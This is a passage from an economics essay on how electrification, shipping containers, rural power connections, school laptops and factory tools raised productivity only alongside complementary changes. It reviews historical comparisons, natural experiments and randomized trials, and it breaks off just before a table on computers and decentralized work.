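| United States | 1919–1929 | 5.3 |
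| United States | 1929–1937 | just under 2 |
| Britain | 1873–1913 | 0.6 |
| Britain | 1924–1937 | 1.9 |
| Japan | 1908–1920 | 2.2 |
| Japan | 1920–1930 | 4.3 |
| Japan | 1930–1938 | 2.2 |

The British experience was similar in some ways. Capital per unit of output fell in every group of manufacturing industries between 1924 and 1937, after rising for half a century, and economic historians of Britain rank electrification first among the reasons.

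David and Wright attribute Britain's slower growth partly to management and schooling. American managers had long experience of paying high wages, which may have made them quicker to reorganize work. In Britain the old apprenticeships were declining and no new system of technical schooling replaced them. Wage growth explains little of the gap, since manufacturing wages, measured against wholesale prices, rose by about 4.5 percent a year in both countries between 1913 and 1924. British employers had much the same reason to economize on labor, but their productivity gains were much smaller.

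Competition may also have mattered. Bakker and colleagues cite research by Marcel Timmer and others that found American firms used new technology much more efficiently than German firms, which cartels protected from competition. Pieter Woltjer found a similar American advantage over British firms.

Lost export markets and an overvalued pound could have done similar damage. A factory with too few orders underuses its workers and machines, so its measured productivity falls regardless of its layout. Its owner also has little reason to build a new plant, and unit drive was most profitable in new plants. On this account, British managers may have known how to use motors but lacked the customers to justify installing them.

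The dates favor the economic explanation somewhat more than David and Wright allow. The usual comparison, annual growth of 1.9 percent in Britain against more than 5 percent in the United States, sets a British period that includes the Depression, 1924 to 1937, against an American boom. If American growth was even through the 1920s, it averaged about 3.2 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, still well ahead of Britain's but by a much smaller margin. British growth was slower before 1929 than after, so it must have exceeded its 1.9 percent average after 1929, when American growth had dropped to just under 2 percent. The gap therefore arose almost entirely in the 1920s. Schools and management habits change slowly, so if they were Britain's main handicap, the gap should have lasted longer. However, the Depression hit American industry harder and may have hidden a continuing American advantage.

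Britain was still building its national grid in 1931, when it left the gold standard and ended the pound's overvaluation. Cheaper power and a cheaper currency would both have helped factories in the 1930s, and national figures cannot separate their effects. The comparison shows that two countries can have the same share of electric power and quite different productivity growth, but it is much weaker evidence that schooling and management caused the difference.

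Japan complicates the American explanation further. By 1930 it had almost completed the change to electric power, going further than the United States with entirely borrowed technology. Many of its small workshops had never used steam, because a steam engine was too expensive. A small electric motor let a weaving shed go straight from hand looms to power looms, and small match factories survived foreign competition by running German-designed machines on electric motors. The motor made mechanization possible in these workshops, which had no old buildings full of shafts to abandon.

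The economist Ryoshin Minami estimates that Japanese productivity growth nearly doubled in the 1920s. Japan had no American-style immigration law, and this growth included industries such as match-making that had relied on low wages. If Minami is right, electrification could raise productivity under institutions other than the American ones. But in older estimates by Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky, manufacturing productivity grew more slowly in the 1920s than in the years before and after. David and Wright prefer Minami's figures because he adjusts for hours of work and for how fully factories used their capital.

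### Ding's argument about engineers

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that some countries gain more than others from the same technology because they have more people who can put it to use. In his account, a general-purpose technology makes a country rich only after it has spread through many industries, which depends more on a broad base of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant ones. Many other accounts of rising powers focus on which country invents the most and dominates new industries.

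Germany is his main example against the rival view. In 1913 it made more than 85 percent of the world's synthetic dyes, and no country was better at combining science with industry. Yet German output per worker in 1911 was about three-quarters of the British level. The United States was weak in chemicals, with seven dye makers in 1914, but its output per worker was already about 18 percent above Britain's.

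Ding recognizes that his American case is an awkward fit for electricity. The United States overtook Britain around 1900, when electric motors still drove only a small part of American machinery. He therefore credits the earlier rise to interchangeable manufacture, in which machine tools cut metal parts precisely enough to fit any product of the same model. Mechanical engineers spread this method from one industry to the next. His evidence on electricity is mainly about delay, including a study of American counties by Sergio Petralia in which adopting electrical technology had no significant effect on growth before 1914.

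Ding, like David and Wright, stresses skills, but for different groups. Ding's account implies that a government should train many more engineers to redesign workplaces, while David and Wright's implies that it should give the general population enough schooling to work in them. The two kinds of training could well be complements, and the American record does not show which was scarcer, because the country was expanding both. Reverse causation is also a problem, since growing industries hire engineers and so encourage colleges to train more.

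### What a few countries can show

Comparative history is good at showing how things happened but much worse at measuring how much each cause contributed. Devine's account explains why a factory could buy motors for thirty years with little benefit, which growth rates could not reveal. David and Wright compare three countries, but the possible causes include power regulation, immigration, wages, schools, management, competition, export markets and the exchange rate. With more causes than countries, several explanations will fit the evidence equally well.

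The cases are also skewed toward successes. Historians study factory electrification because it eventually raised productivity, and they study the United States in the 1920s because the productivity surge there was so large. Countries where factories bought motors but productivity never recovered would be more informative. Ding reduces this problem by including Japan, which led the world in making key electronic goods in the 1980s but fell behind the United States in spreading computers through its economy and stopped catching up in income. He still has only three main cases, and David and Wright warn against using the history of dynamos to predict that of computers.

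Bakker and colleagues compare industries and Petralia compares counties, which gives many more observations, all within one country and under the same national laws. This removes differences such as the exchange rate, but it also removes most differences in institutions. A federal immigration law, for example, applies to every industry, so a comparison between industries can detect its effect only if some of them had relied on immigrants more than others.

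Another difficulty is that the institutions may not have arisen independently of electricity. If electrified factories produced them, their apparent contribution to productivity may be partly a result of electrification. State regulation of power companies could not have existed without electricity. High schools were partly independent of it, since they were expanding before the surge, but hiring by diploma then added to public support for them. Employers adopted the new employment practices in response to both scarce labor and the demands of electrified plants.

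The end of mass immigration is the best candidate for an outside cause. World War I interrupted immigration, and Congress then restricted it for reasons that had little to do with electric motors. David and Wright therefore treat the change in the labor market and the spread of electricity as largely independent developments that coincided in the 1920s. This rules out electrification as the cause of the labor shortage, but it doesn't isolate the shortage's effect. Wages rose about as fast in Britain, which had no such law, and David and Wright attribute the rise in both countries to worldwide inflation and the deflation that followed. The American restrictions also took effect just as power was getting cheaper and companies were building new plants. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to compare towns that had depended heavily on immigrant workers with towns that had not, and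 see whether factories in the first group redesigned their floors sooner.

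## Natural experiments with container ports

Container ports allow comparisons that factory electrification did not. Countries opened them at different dates, some goods don't fit in a container, and some harbors happened to be deep enough for the new ships. Economists have used all three differences to estimate the container's benefits. But like the electric motor, the container brought little benefit until complementary changes were in place.

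### What the box needed

Before containers, dockworkers moved barrels, sacks and crates by hand, and a ship spent about two-thirds of its time in port. Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2015), in *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*, cite a truckload of medicine sent from Chicago to Nancy, France, for which port costs made up 48.7 percent of the total cost and the ocean crossing 24.4 percent. American, British and French railway companies had experimented with sealed boxes before the Second World War, but there were no suitable cranes and the unions resisted new ways of working.

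The first container voyage, in 1956, carried 58 boxes on a converted wartime tanker and used cranes designed for other cargo. The first purpose-built container crane started work in January 1959. It could load a 40,000-pound box every three minutes, or 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times the rate of a gang of dockworkers. Shorter port stays made larger ships profitable, and these needed deeper berths. Terminals also needed open land for stacking boxes. Seattle's port quadrupled in area between 1961 and 1973 (Ducruet, Juhász and colleagues, 2024, *All aboard*).

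At first each shipping line chose its own container size. Some used 35-foot containers, the longest that trucks could pull on American highways, while others preferred smaller ones that forklifts could move. In 1961 the Federal Maritime Board, an American regulator, announced standard lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet and limited its construction subsidies to ships designed for them. The International Organization for Standardization adopted these lengths in 1964, and rules for strength and lifting in 1965. Because any carrier could use the standard containers, leasing companies then bought large fleets of them, and exporters no longer had to buy their own.

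American transport law treated trucks, trains and ships as separate businesses. The Interstate Commerce Commission controlled the rates and routes of truckers and railways, and Malcom McLean, the entrepreneur behind the 1956 voyage, had to give up his trucking company to own a shipping line. According to *Why Containerization Didn't Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First* (Bridgman 2021), companies and regulators had solved the problems that kept containers out of American foreign trade by the mid-1960s. Door-to-door service inland took longer. In 1980 Congress made it easier to start a trucking company and let railways negotiate prices and long-term contracts with their customers. In 1984 it let shipping lines agree on a single price for the sea and land legs of a journey.

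Where these complements were in place, the change was fast. Between 1965 and 1970–71, British and European dockworkers went from handling 1.7 tons of cargo an hour each to 30, and the journey between Europe and Australia fell from 70 days to 34. Containers carried about 20 percent of the British cargo suited to them in 1967 and about 80 percent in 1973. The Comoros Islands, by contrast, had no container terminal, and crews there lowered the boxes onto modified rowing boats.

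### Trade before and after containers

Bernhofen and colleagues tracked trade by product among 157 countries from 1962 to 1990. They used industry yearbooks to find the year in which each country first handled containers at a port or railway terminal. Between 1966 and 1983, 122 countries began handling containers, and the other 35 still had no such facilities in 1990. They count a pair of countries as containerized once both handle containers, because a container needs a crane at each end of the trip.

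The method is difference-in-differences, which here compares the change in trade over time between country pairs that had containerized with the change between pairs that had not. The estimates allow for anything that changed a country's trade with all its partners at once, such as an economic boom, and for anything that changed world trade in a particular product.

Containerization raised trade among 22 rich countries by a cumulative 1,240 percent over 15 years, and trade across all pairs of countries by 900 percent. The same method gives increases in trade between rich countries of 68 percent from a free-trade agreement and 194 percent from joint membership of GATT, the main international trade treaty.

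The thirteenfold estimate is an average over hundreds of thousands of trade flows, each being one product traded between two countries, and a tiny flow counts as much as a huge one. The median flow was worth only $78,000, so multiplying it by 13 adds very little to the world total. The estimate therefore does not mean that containers multiplied total world trade by thirteen. After inflation, total trade grew only about sevenfold between the early 1960s and 1990.

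A second comparison is between goods that fit in a container and goods that don't, such as heavy machinery and some steel products. The German Engineers Society listed the suitable products in 1968. Among pairs that had containerized, trade in suitable goods grew only modestly faster than trade in the rest.

| Comparison | 22 rich countries | All 157 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Containerized pairs against other pairs | +1,240% | +900% |
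| Did trade growth already differ before containers? | Not clearly | Yes, by about 35% over five years |
| Goods that fit containers against goods that don't | +17.4% | +14.1% |
| Did trade growth already differ before containers? | Not clearly | No |

When Bernhofen and colleagues compare pairs of countries, they count anything else that drew two countries together at the time as an effect of the container. Comparing goods within the same pair removes that problem, but it also removes part of the container's effect, because better ports and railways also helped goods that didn't fit in a container. The first figure is therefore probably too high and the second too low, so the true effect probably lies somewhere in the very wide range between them.

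The 35 percent in the table is a pre-trend, meaning that trade between the pairs that were about to containerize was already growing faster before the change, probably because growing trade was one reason to build a container port. Some of the later growth would have happened without containers, so the 900 percent is not a reliable estimate of their effect. The 1,240 percent is more credible, but in some alternative versions of the estimate the rich pairs also had a pre-trend, in their case of slower growth. The estimate for later years is also limited because all 22 rich countries had containers by 1973, so it has to come from comparing early adopters with slightly later ones.

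Tariff cuts may have distorted even the safer-looking comparison between goods. Bernhofen and colleagues argue that it is hard to think of another cause that would affect only the goods that fit in containers, but Bridgman identifies one in the Kennedy Round, an agreement to cut tariffs. Most rich countries carried it out between 1967 and 1972, while they were adopting containers. The biggest American cuts were on manufactured goods, most of which fit in containers. Bernhofen and colleagues allow for GATT membership but not for each country's tariff on each product, so lower tariffs may explain some of the 17.4 percent.

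The figure also depends on which goods are listed as suitable. When Bernhofen and colleagues drop from the unsuitable group any goods that American importers were regularly shipping in containers by 2003, the estimate for rich countries rises to 85 percent over ten years. But that version also shows signs that trade in the suitable goods was already growing faster before containers arrived.

### Why poorer countries gained less

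In the first five years, containerization raised trade by 271 percent across all countries, compared with 168 percent among the rich ones. The effect then faded much faster in the wider group. Bernhofen and colleagues suggest that developing countries lacked the factories, or the roads and railways, to take full advantage of the new ports. They did not measure inland transport, so this is only an interpretation of the result.

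Other evidence is consistent with this. Rua (2012), in *Fixed Costs, Network Effects, and the International Diffusion of Containerization*, found that containerized trade spread more slowly than container ports did, so having a terminal was evidently not enough to fill it. Ganapati and Wong (2023), in *How Far Goods Travel*, cite an estimate that domestic trade costs are four times as high in Nigeria as in the United States. A cheaper sea crossing is worth less to a manufacturer who still pays a lot to reach the port. But the pre-trend makes the early figure for all countries unreliable, and if that figure is too high, some of the apparent fading may not be real.

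### Harbor depth and the growth of towns

Towns that were going to grow anyway are attractive places for ports, so comparing towns with and without container ports would be misleading. *The Local Impact of Containerization* (Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua, 2018) avoids this problem by using the depth of American harbors in 1953. Ships of that time rarely needed more than 30 feet of water, so extra depth was of little use to a port. Container ships needed much deeper water, and dredging was expensive, so container terminals were cheaper to build in harbors that were already deep. This makes depth an instrumental variable, which affects who gets the technology but should not otherwise affect the outcome.

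Counties within 100 kilometers of a container port gained about 70 percent more population between 1950 and 2010 than counties more than 300 kilometers away. The effect shrank with distance. Pay per worker hardly changed, as one would expect if people keep moving in until rising land prices cancel the advantage of living there. The gains were concentrated in counties that began with few people and little manufacturing, where land was probably cheap. Of the ten largest American ports in 1955, Manhattan and Newport News never adopted containers.

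Brooks and colleagues tested whether harbor depth might reflect some other cause of growth. Counties near very deep harbors had grown no faster than others between 1910 and 1950. Around the Great Lakes, where shallow ports adopted containers anyway, depth had no clear connection with population growth. Both results support the method. It is harder to tell how much of the growth was new. The researchers argue that containers must have created some growth, because otherwise about half the 1950 population would have had to move. But the American population doubled over the period, and container ports may partly have influenced where the additional people settled, in which case some of the growth near ports came at the expense of other counties.

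Ducruet and colleagues applied a similar method to 553 port cities around the world from 1950 to 1990. They measured the natural depth of the sea a few kilometers from each port, where dredging was unlikely to have changed it. Depth made no difference to the growth of shipping in the 1950s, but from 1970 onward deeper ports gained more traffic. But the effect of shipping on the cities' populations was too small to distinguish from zero.

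The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. Brooks and colleagues compare places near a port with places far from one, while Ducruet and colleagues compare port cities with one another. Only 40 of the cities in the second study are American, and North America may have been unusual. A port can also help the region around it while bringing its own city noise, pollution and the loss of land.

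### The gain to the world

Comparisons between cities can't show how much the whole world gained, because a port may have taken traffic from its neighbor. To estimate the global gain, Ducruet and colleagues built a model of 2,636 trading cities, in which landowners decide how much land to give to the port, and fitted it to the world in 1990. By comparing the model with and without containerization, they estimated that containers raised world welfare, which reflects both what people can buy and how pleasant their city is, by 3.4 percent.

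That figure already accounts for the cost of the extra land that ports took. The land was worth 0.28 percent of world GDP, which reduced the gain by 8 percent, from about 3.7 percent. Ports can also be a poor use of land in a productive city. When the researchers simulated Chinese investment in competing ports, Singapore lost about half its shipping but its GDP rose by 1 percent.

The 3.4 percent estimate depends on the model. Ducruet and colleagues took most of the model's parameters from earlier studies, including how readily people move between cities. Everyone in the model has a job, so it leaves out what dockworkers lost. Even so, a permanent gain of 3.4 percent from one change in freight handling is large, and it seems far more plausible than any gain inferred from a thirteenfold rise in trade.

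### Did freight get cheaper?

These estimates are puzzling because it is hard to find a fall in freight rates when containers arrived. Hummels (2007), in *Transportation Costs and International Trade in the Second Era of Globalization*, concludes that ocean shipping costs, as a share of the value of the goods, are "not much lower today than in the 1950s". Rising costs, such as fuel in the 1970s, had offset most of the benefit of better technology.

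Official American freight figures begin only in 1974, when containers were already common. For earlier years, Bridgman used a forgotten government survey of import costs. Freight costs fell from 10 percent of the value of imports in 1965 to 6.7 percent in 1973, but most of the fall came in 1965–66, before containers had spread in foreign trade. Costs were flat from 1967 to 1972, and they fell least for the goods best suited to containers. At the port of New York and New Jersey, cargo handled per hour of work more than doubled between 1966 and 1975. In a competitive market, labor costs per ton would have fallen by about 58 percent, but they fell by only 14 percent after inflation, partly because union agreements compensated dockworkers for lost work.

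Freight costs fell later, by 2.4 percentage points between 1973 and 1988. Bridgman credits containers with much of this drop, but their share is uncertain because other things were also changing, including the price of oil. Ganapati and Wong estimate that the cost of moving a ton of goods one kilometer fell by 33 to 39 percent between 1970 and 2014, but this covers every kind of transport, including planes and trucks.

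One reply is that the main benefit was better service, which freight rates don't measure. Bernhofen and colleagues quote Hummels himself suggesting this. Goods arrived sooner and more predictably, and fewer went missing. These gains are hard to value. Cargo between Europe and Australia was then worth about £60 a ton, so at an interest rate of 15 percent, saving 36 days was worth about 90 pence a ton, or 1.5 percent of the cargo's value. But Brooks and colleagues cite research in which each day in transit costs between 0.6 and 2.1 percent of a good's value, which would make 36 days worth at least 20 percent. Buyers may care about speed for reasons other than interest, such as getting clothes into shops before the season ends. However, that research may not apply to a voyage this long or to goods that don't spoil.

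The evidence on theft is similarly uncertain. Brooks and colleagues cite an estimate that pilferage took roughly 25 percent of cargo before containers and almost none afterwards. That figure is very unlikely to hold for trade in general, because insurance between Europe and Australia cost only 24 pence a ton in 1965, or 0.4 percent of the cargo's value. Containers cut it to 4 pence. Speed and reliability could explain why trade grew without cheaper freight, but nobody has measured them well enough to show that they do.

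### One complement at a time

These studies mostly measure the container together with everything that came with it. A country that Bernhofen and colleagues count as containerized had usually acquired cranes, a terminal and rail or truck connections within a few years, so their estimate doesn't separate the container's effect from theirs. Harbor depth helps predict where companies built terminals, but it doesn't isolate the container's effect either, because a terminal also came with cranes and a large area of land.

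Two studies do isolate a single complement. Bernhofen and colleagues control for each country's overall change in trade, so their estimate for pairs measures the additional trade when both countries have container facilities. One country's terminal is the complement to its partner's, which is close to the interaction in the factory example, though the problems with the comparison between pairs still apply. Ducruet and colleagues isolate land. They measured how much of the area around each city was water, wetland or steep slope, where building is difficult. Deep harbors attracted much less additional shipping in cities that were short of land, even though those cities had access to the same ships and standard containers.

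No such comparison exists for the international size standards, because they were available to every country just before containers entered foreign trade. The American laws of 1980 applied to the whole country at once, so there are no unaffected American ports to compare. The standards may have been the most important complement, but comparing ports or countries can't show whether they were.

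## Randomized trials of electricity, computers and factory tools

The container studies depended on lucky accidents such as deep harbors. In a randomized trial, researchers draw lots to decide who gets the technology. If enough people take part, winners and losers start out about equally rich and ambitious, so a later difference too large to be chance comes from the technology. Researchers can also draw lots for a complement, such as a new pay arrangement, among firms that already have the technology.

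### Electricity connections in rural Kenya

By 2013 the Kenyan government had run power lines to most rural schools, clinics and markets, but few of the homes nearby had connected. A connection cost $398, and most rural households had an annual income of less than $1,000 per person. For *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (2019), Lee, Miguel and Wolfram worked with the government's Rural Electrification Authority in 150 communities. They surveyed 2,289 unconnected households, all within 600 meters of a transformer, and drew lots to decide which communities would get a discount. Households had eight weeks to accept. Those with a discount could also get a light socket, two power outlets and a meter for free.

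| Price of a connection | Communities | Households | Share that connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $398 (no discount) | 75 | 1,150 | 1.3% |
| $284 | 25 | 380 | 7.1% |
| $171 | 25 | 379 | 23.7% |
| Free | 25 | 380 | about 95% |

The government had expected many more households to pay $171, and it used that forecast to justify a national program at that price. A household that pays $171 must value the connection at $171 or more, so the shares of households that connect at different prices show roughly what a whole community would pay. Lee and colleagues estimated that households value a connection at $147 on average. Connecting everyone in a community would cost about $739 per household, even with the poles and wires shared, so society would lose about $590 on each connection unless it brought benefits that the households had not considered.

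Lee and colleagues looked for such benefits in surveys about 16 and 32 months after connection. Households that had accepted a free connection spent about $2 more a month on electricity and about $1 less on kerosene, and more of them owned televisions and irons. Their assets, consumption, health and children's test scores did not measurably improve. The average effect across all the economic outcomes was 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how much households typically differ), and the margin of error rules out anything much above 0.14. People with connections reported being more satisfied with life, though they may have been trying to please the interviewers.

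### American farms and Indian villages

Other studies of rural electrification have found much larger benefits. Fewer than 10 percent of American farms had electricity in 1930, and nearly all had it by 1960. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) compared 2,162 rural counties by how much their distance to the nearest large power plant fell as utilities built new plants. Utilities chose the sites to serve cities cheaply, and nearby farms could have used only about a tenth of a typical plant's output, so farm demand is unlikely to have influenced where the plants were built.

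Land and house prices rose where electricity became easier to get. Lewis and Severnini infer from these prices that a typical farm household would have given up 24 percent of its annual income for electricity. Extending the grid was worthwhile even with fewer than four farms per mile of line. By 2000, counties that gained access early had 15 percent more people than similar counties that gained it late, although some of those people may have settled there instead of in the later counties.

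Differences in measurement explain little of the gap between the American and Kenyan results. Local pay hardly changed in America, and Lewis and Severnini attribute about 60 percent of the benefit there to better homes, which income figures miss. But the price offers in Kenya also capture the value of comfort, since a family that badly wants electric light will pay for it if it can.

Burlig and Preonas (2024), in *Out of the Darkness and into the Light?*, studied India's national electrification program, which began in 2005 and reached more than 400,000 villages. At first, a village qualified only if it contained a neighborhood of at least 300 people. Burlig and Preonas used regression discontinuity to compare villages just above and just below this cutoff. This comes close to a lottery because the two groups should be much alike. They also compared districts that joined the program early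 with those that joined late. Electricity use rose, but after three to five years the program had raised spending per person by at most 2 percent in villages near the cutoff.

Burlig and Preonas estimated the yearly return over 20 years from connecting every household in a village. Governments commonly require a return of 10 to 12 percent.

| Village population | Estimated yearly return |
|---|---|
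| 300 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 13% |
| 2,000 | 33% |

Much of this difference comes from cost. The estimate assumes a fixed cost of 1.8 million rupees per village plus 2,200 per household. With five people to a household, the fixed cost comes to 30,000 rupees per household in a village of 300 and only 4,500 in a village of 2,000. Households in the larger villages used only about a third more electricity. The number of firms grew by 10 percent in villages of more than 3,000 people, with no clear growth in small ones, which suggests that larger villages also did more with their power. But the estimated effect on spending in larger villages is consistent with anything from a large fall to a tripling.

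The Kenyan communities averaged about 535 people, so the trial took place where the Indian results would predict a poor return.

### Which complement was missing?

Some of the earlier studies probably overstated the benefits of electricity. *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development?* (Lee and colleagues, 2019) discusses Taryn Dinkelman's well-known study of South Africa, which found that electrification raised women's employment by 9 percentage points or more, from a base of 7 percent. Dinkelman relied on power lines being cheaper to build on flat land. But roads are cheaper to build there too, and other researchers later found that the slope of the land was related to employment even in areas without electricity.

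The remaining gap could come from a lack of credit, appliances, reliable power or markets, or from too little time. Credit clearly affected who connected in Kenya. When asked about a price of $171, 57.6 percent of households said they would pay it, but only 27.2 percent said they would if they had to find the money within six weeks. That is close to the 23.7 percent who paid in the trial. However, households with a free connection didn't need a loan to get it, and they also gained almost nothing.

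Credit may matter more for buying appliances. From 1934 the American government backed cheap loans for wiring and appliances, and Lewis and Severnini think these loans explain part of the large American benefit. They can't test this by comparing counties, because the loans were available nationwide. Income is at least as likely an explanation. American income per person in 1935 was about eight times that of Kenya or India when their programs began. Lewis and Severnini's calculations assume that a household used 3,854 kilowatt-hours a year, about 30 times what newly connected Kenyan households used.

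In the 1920s, an experiment at Red Wing, Minnesota, gave eight farms free use of appliances and electric machinery along with their power. The farms used 50 percent more electricity than the planners had predicted. In Kenya, households got sockets, and demand fell far short of the forecast. The contrast suggests that supplying appliances may help, though eight farms are too few to prove much. In a further analysis of the Kenyan trial, Lee and colleagues estimate that among households willing to pay at least $171, a connection raised the number of appliance types they owned by 83 percent. It did not raise the number among households that would connect only at a lower price. The households willing to pay more were few, and they were also richer and better educated, so this doesn't show that giving appliances to the others would have helped.

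Power was unreliable in Kenya. During the 14 months in which households were being connected, 29 of the 150 transformers had long blackouts, averaging four months. But better supply may not be enough. When Burlig and Preonas looked only at Indian districts with at least ten hours of power a day, the estimated return rose from 33 to 75 percent in villages of 2,000 people but stayed at 13 percent in villages of 1,000. Reliable power seems to have helped most where there was already enough business to use it. Fetter and Usmani, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that the Indian program created more jobs outside farming in villages where the price of guar, a local crop, was booming.

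Too little time is the weakest explanation so far. Masselus (2024) followed 41 communities in Rwanda for up to ten years after the grid arrived. Almost half of the households still had no connection. Connected households used little electricity, and their use had not grown. The American farms had benefited within a decade or two.

Lee and colleagues also calculated what would happen in Kenya if several things improved at once. Their scenario assumes 30 years of income growth, easier credit, no transformer failures, no delays in connecting homes and no waste in construction, where contractors had put up 21 percent fewer poles than planned. Together, these changes turn the loss of about $590 per household into a gain of $83. The assumptions are optimistic, and an electricity company can't control income growth. But the result suggests that the quality of the utility and the credit market could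 affect whether connecting a village is worthwhile, as well as how worthwhile it is.

### Laptops and lessons

The One Laptop per Child program supplied laptops to children in more than 40 countries. A trial in Peru used a lottery to decide which of 531 rural primary schools would receive them. According to VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child*, achievement and enrollment had not improved after 15 months. A supporter of the program could have argued at that point that teachers needed more time to learn to use the laptops, which is the argument behind the J-curve.

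Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the long run*, used ten years of official records to follow the schools and pupils in a randomized trial of school laptops. They found that the laptops had no significant effect on academic performance, on finishing primary or secondary school, or on going to university. They also found some evidence that pupils in the laptop schools moved up through the grades more slowly.

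A trial in Delhi had a very different result. Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019), in *Disrupting Education?*, used a lottery to give middle-school students vouchers for an after-school program built around teaching software. The trial had 619 students, according to the research network J-PAL. After four and a half months, lottery winners scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than losers in math and 0.23 higher in Hindi. A gain of 0.37 would move a student from the middle of the class to above about 64 percent of it. Not all winners attended regularly, and Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 90 days of attendance would raise math scores by 0.6 standard deviations.

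The software worked out what each student already knew and set lessons at that level. This mattered because the students were several grades behind the curriculum, and the gap was wider in higher grades. A teacher following the eighth-grade textbook can do little for a student who reads at a fourth-grade level. Weaker students gained about as many points as stronger ones, but weaker students in the control group learned almost nothing in the same months, so the program made a much larger difference to the weaker students' progress.

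The laptops in Peru probably lacked a complement that the Delhi program supplied, namely teaching suited to the child, but neither trial proves this. The Peruvian pupils were younger and lived in the countryside, while the Delhi students lived in a large city and had entered a lottery for extra lessons. The Delhi program also added hours of study, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time rather than the software. Separating these effects would require a trial that gives some students extra lessons without software and others the same software during ordinary school hours. The Cato Institute's *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* attributes many of the gains in other trials to programs that combined guided learning with extra time, and notes that much less is known about how to use technology well in ordinary lessons, where AI might help.

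The Delhi result also covers less than five months. The gains in test scores could fade, and finding out whether they led to more schooling would require a ten-year follow-up like the one in Peru.

### A better way to cut soccer balls

In a trial in Pakistan, the complement cost $270. Factories in Sialkot make about 30 million soccer balls a year, mostly from 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels. Workers called cutters use a metal die to stamp the panels out of sheets of artificial leather. For *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues invented a die that fits more pentagons onto each sheet. They estimate that it lowers a factory's total costs by about 1 percent. The average profit margin was 8 percent of sales, so that saving would raise profits by more than a tenth.

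In May 2012 Atkin and colleagues gave the die to 35 firms chosen at random. Another 18 firms received $300, the value of the die, and 79 received nothing. The researchers expected the firms with the die to start using it quickly and planned to study how it spread to the others. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls.

When Atkin and colleagues asked the other owners why they hadn't adopted the new die, they most often said that their employees had resisted. More than 90 percent of the firms paid cutters purely by the piece. Cutters would work more slowly and earn less while they learned to use the die, and the owner would keep the savings on leather. Some cutters told their employers that the die didn't work well. One of the largest firms, which paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a bonus, had not been given a die but bought 40 of them.

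So the researchers ran another trial in September 2013 among the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. In 16 of them, they only reminded the owner of its benefits. In the other 15, they also explained the conflict of interest and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's pay, for showing the owner that they could use the die properly. Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted it. Within six months, five of the 13 in the bonus group had adopted it, and none of the 13 in the other group had. If the bonus had made no difference, the chance of all five being in the bonus group would have been about 2 percent.

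Five firms are a small basis for any general claim, but this trial's design suits the question better than those of the other trials because all 31 firms already had the technology and the researchers assigned only the complement. J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* reports that worker and manager ability, firm size and output quality did not explain which firms adopted the die.

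The median firm stood to save about $413 a month, so an owner could have recovered the cost of the bonuses in three weeks. Atkin and colleagues suggest that owners either hadn't thought of changing how they paid people or expected it to be more trouble than it was worth. The bonus also worked as a small safeguard, because it compensated workers who would otherwise have lost pay. The guards and retraining discussed earlier were purely a cost to the factory owner, but in Sialkot, sharing some of the gain with the cutters allowed the owner to get the rest.

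### What researchers can't assign by lot

Most of these trials were short. The final Kenyan survey came 32 months after connection, and the Pakistani researchers tracked adoption for about a year after the bonuses. Both periods were too short to observe changes as slow as the redesign of American factories. The Peruvian follow-up shows that researchers can wait longer when official records track the participants, but they can still study only the version of the technology they handed out. Studying a household that received two power outlets in 2014 reveals little about what it would do with the cheaper and better appliances of 2034.

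Randomized trials of electricity may not capture benefits that spread beyond the connected households. Lee and colleagues found no clear benefit to neighbors, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. A trial of scattered villages would also miss any factories and repair shops that come only when a whole region is connected. Lewis and Severnini found that by 2000, American counties that got electricity early had over 22 percent more jobs in shops and construction than counties that got it late. Larger trials are hard to arrange because governments are rarely willing to let researchers decide by lot where a power grid goes.

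The trials also included only people who had not already bought the technology. The Kenyan households had gone without a connection at the usual price. Nearby homes that had already paid for one used about 70 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with about 11 for the newly connected, so the trial is probably a poor guide to how much the earliest customers benefited.

Institutions are the hardest factor to test, because researchers can't randomly assign a legal system. All 150 Kenyan communities had the same electricity company and national laws, and similar problems with contractors and banks. The trial measured what a connection was worth under those institutions, and a reformed utility would have changed the results both in communities offered discounted connections and in those that weren't.

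## Company data on computers and management

Between 1980 and 1995, output per hour of work grew by 2.3 percent a year in Europe and 1.3 percent in the United States. Between 1995 and 2006, it grew by 1.4 percent a year in Europe and 2.2 percent in the United States. Yet firms in both places could buy the same computers at similar prices. In *Americans Do IT Better*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) tried to find out why American firms seemed to get more from their computers.

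Productivity growth sped up about as much among European makers of computers and semiconductors as among American ones. Europe fell behind in the industries that use computers heavily, mainly wholesale, retail and finance. Labor market reforms may explain some of Europe's slowdown, because they brought less skilled people into work and so lowered average output per hour, but most economists think a substantial gap remained even after accounting for this.

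The American advantage could come from the country's large market, tough competition, light regulation and many graduates, or from the way American companies manage people. American-owned shops in Britain help separate these explanations because they follow British law and sell to British customers but use some of their parent companies' methods.

### Computers, skills and decentralized work

Economists already had some evidence that computers benefit companies more in some kinds of workplace than in others. In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) tested whether computers, reorganized work and new products complement one another. They surveyed senior personnel managers at about 400 large American companies in 1995 and 1996, and matched the answers to the companies' accounts and records of their computer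 hardware. To measure decentralization, they asked questions such as whether employees worked in self-managing teams and who set the pace and method of work. To measure skills, they used workers' education and managers' ratings of their workers.

The researchers first tested whether computers, decentralized work and skilled workers went together. Companies with more computers than others of similar size in the same industry did tend to have more of the other two. But this could also happen if companies with plenty of cash spent it on all three at once, so the researchers then tested whether the combinations were more productive. An early version of the study split the companies into high and low groups on each measure. The table shows how much more or less each group produced than companies low on both measures, given the same labor and capital.

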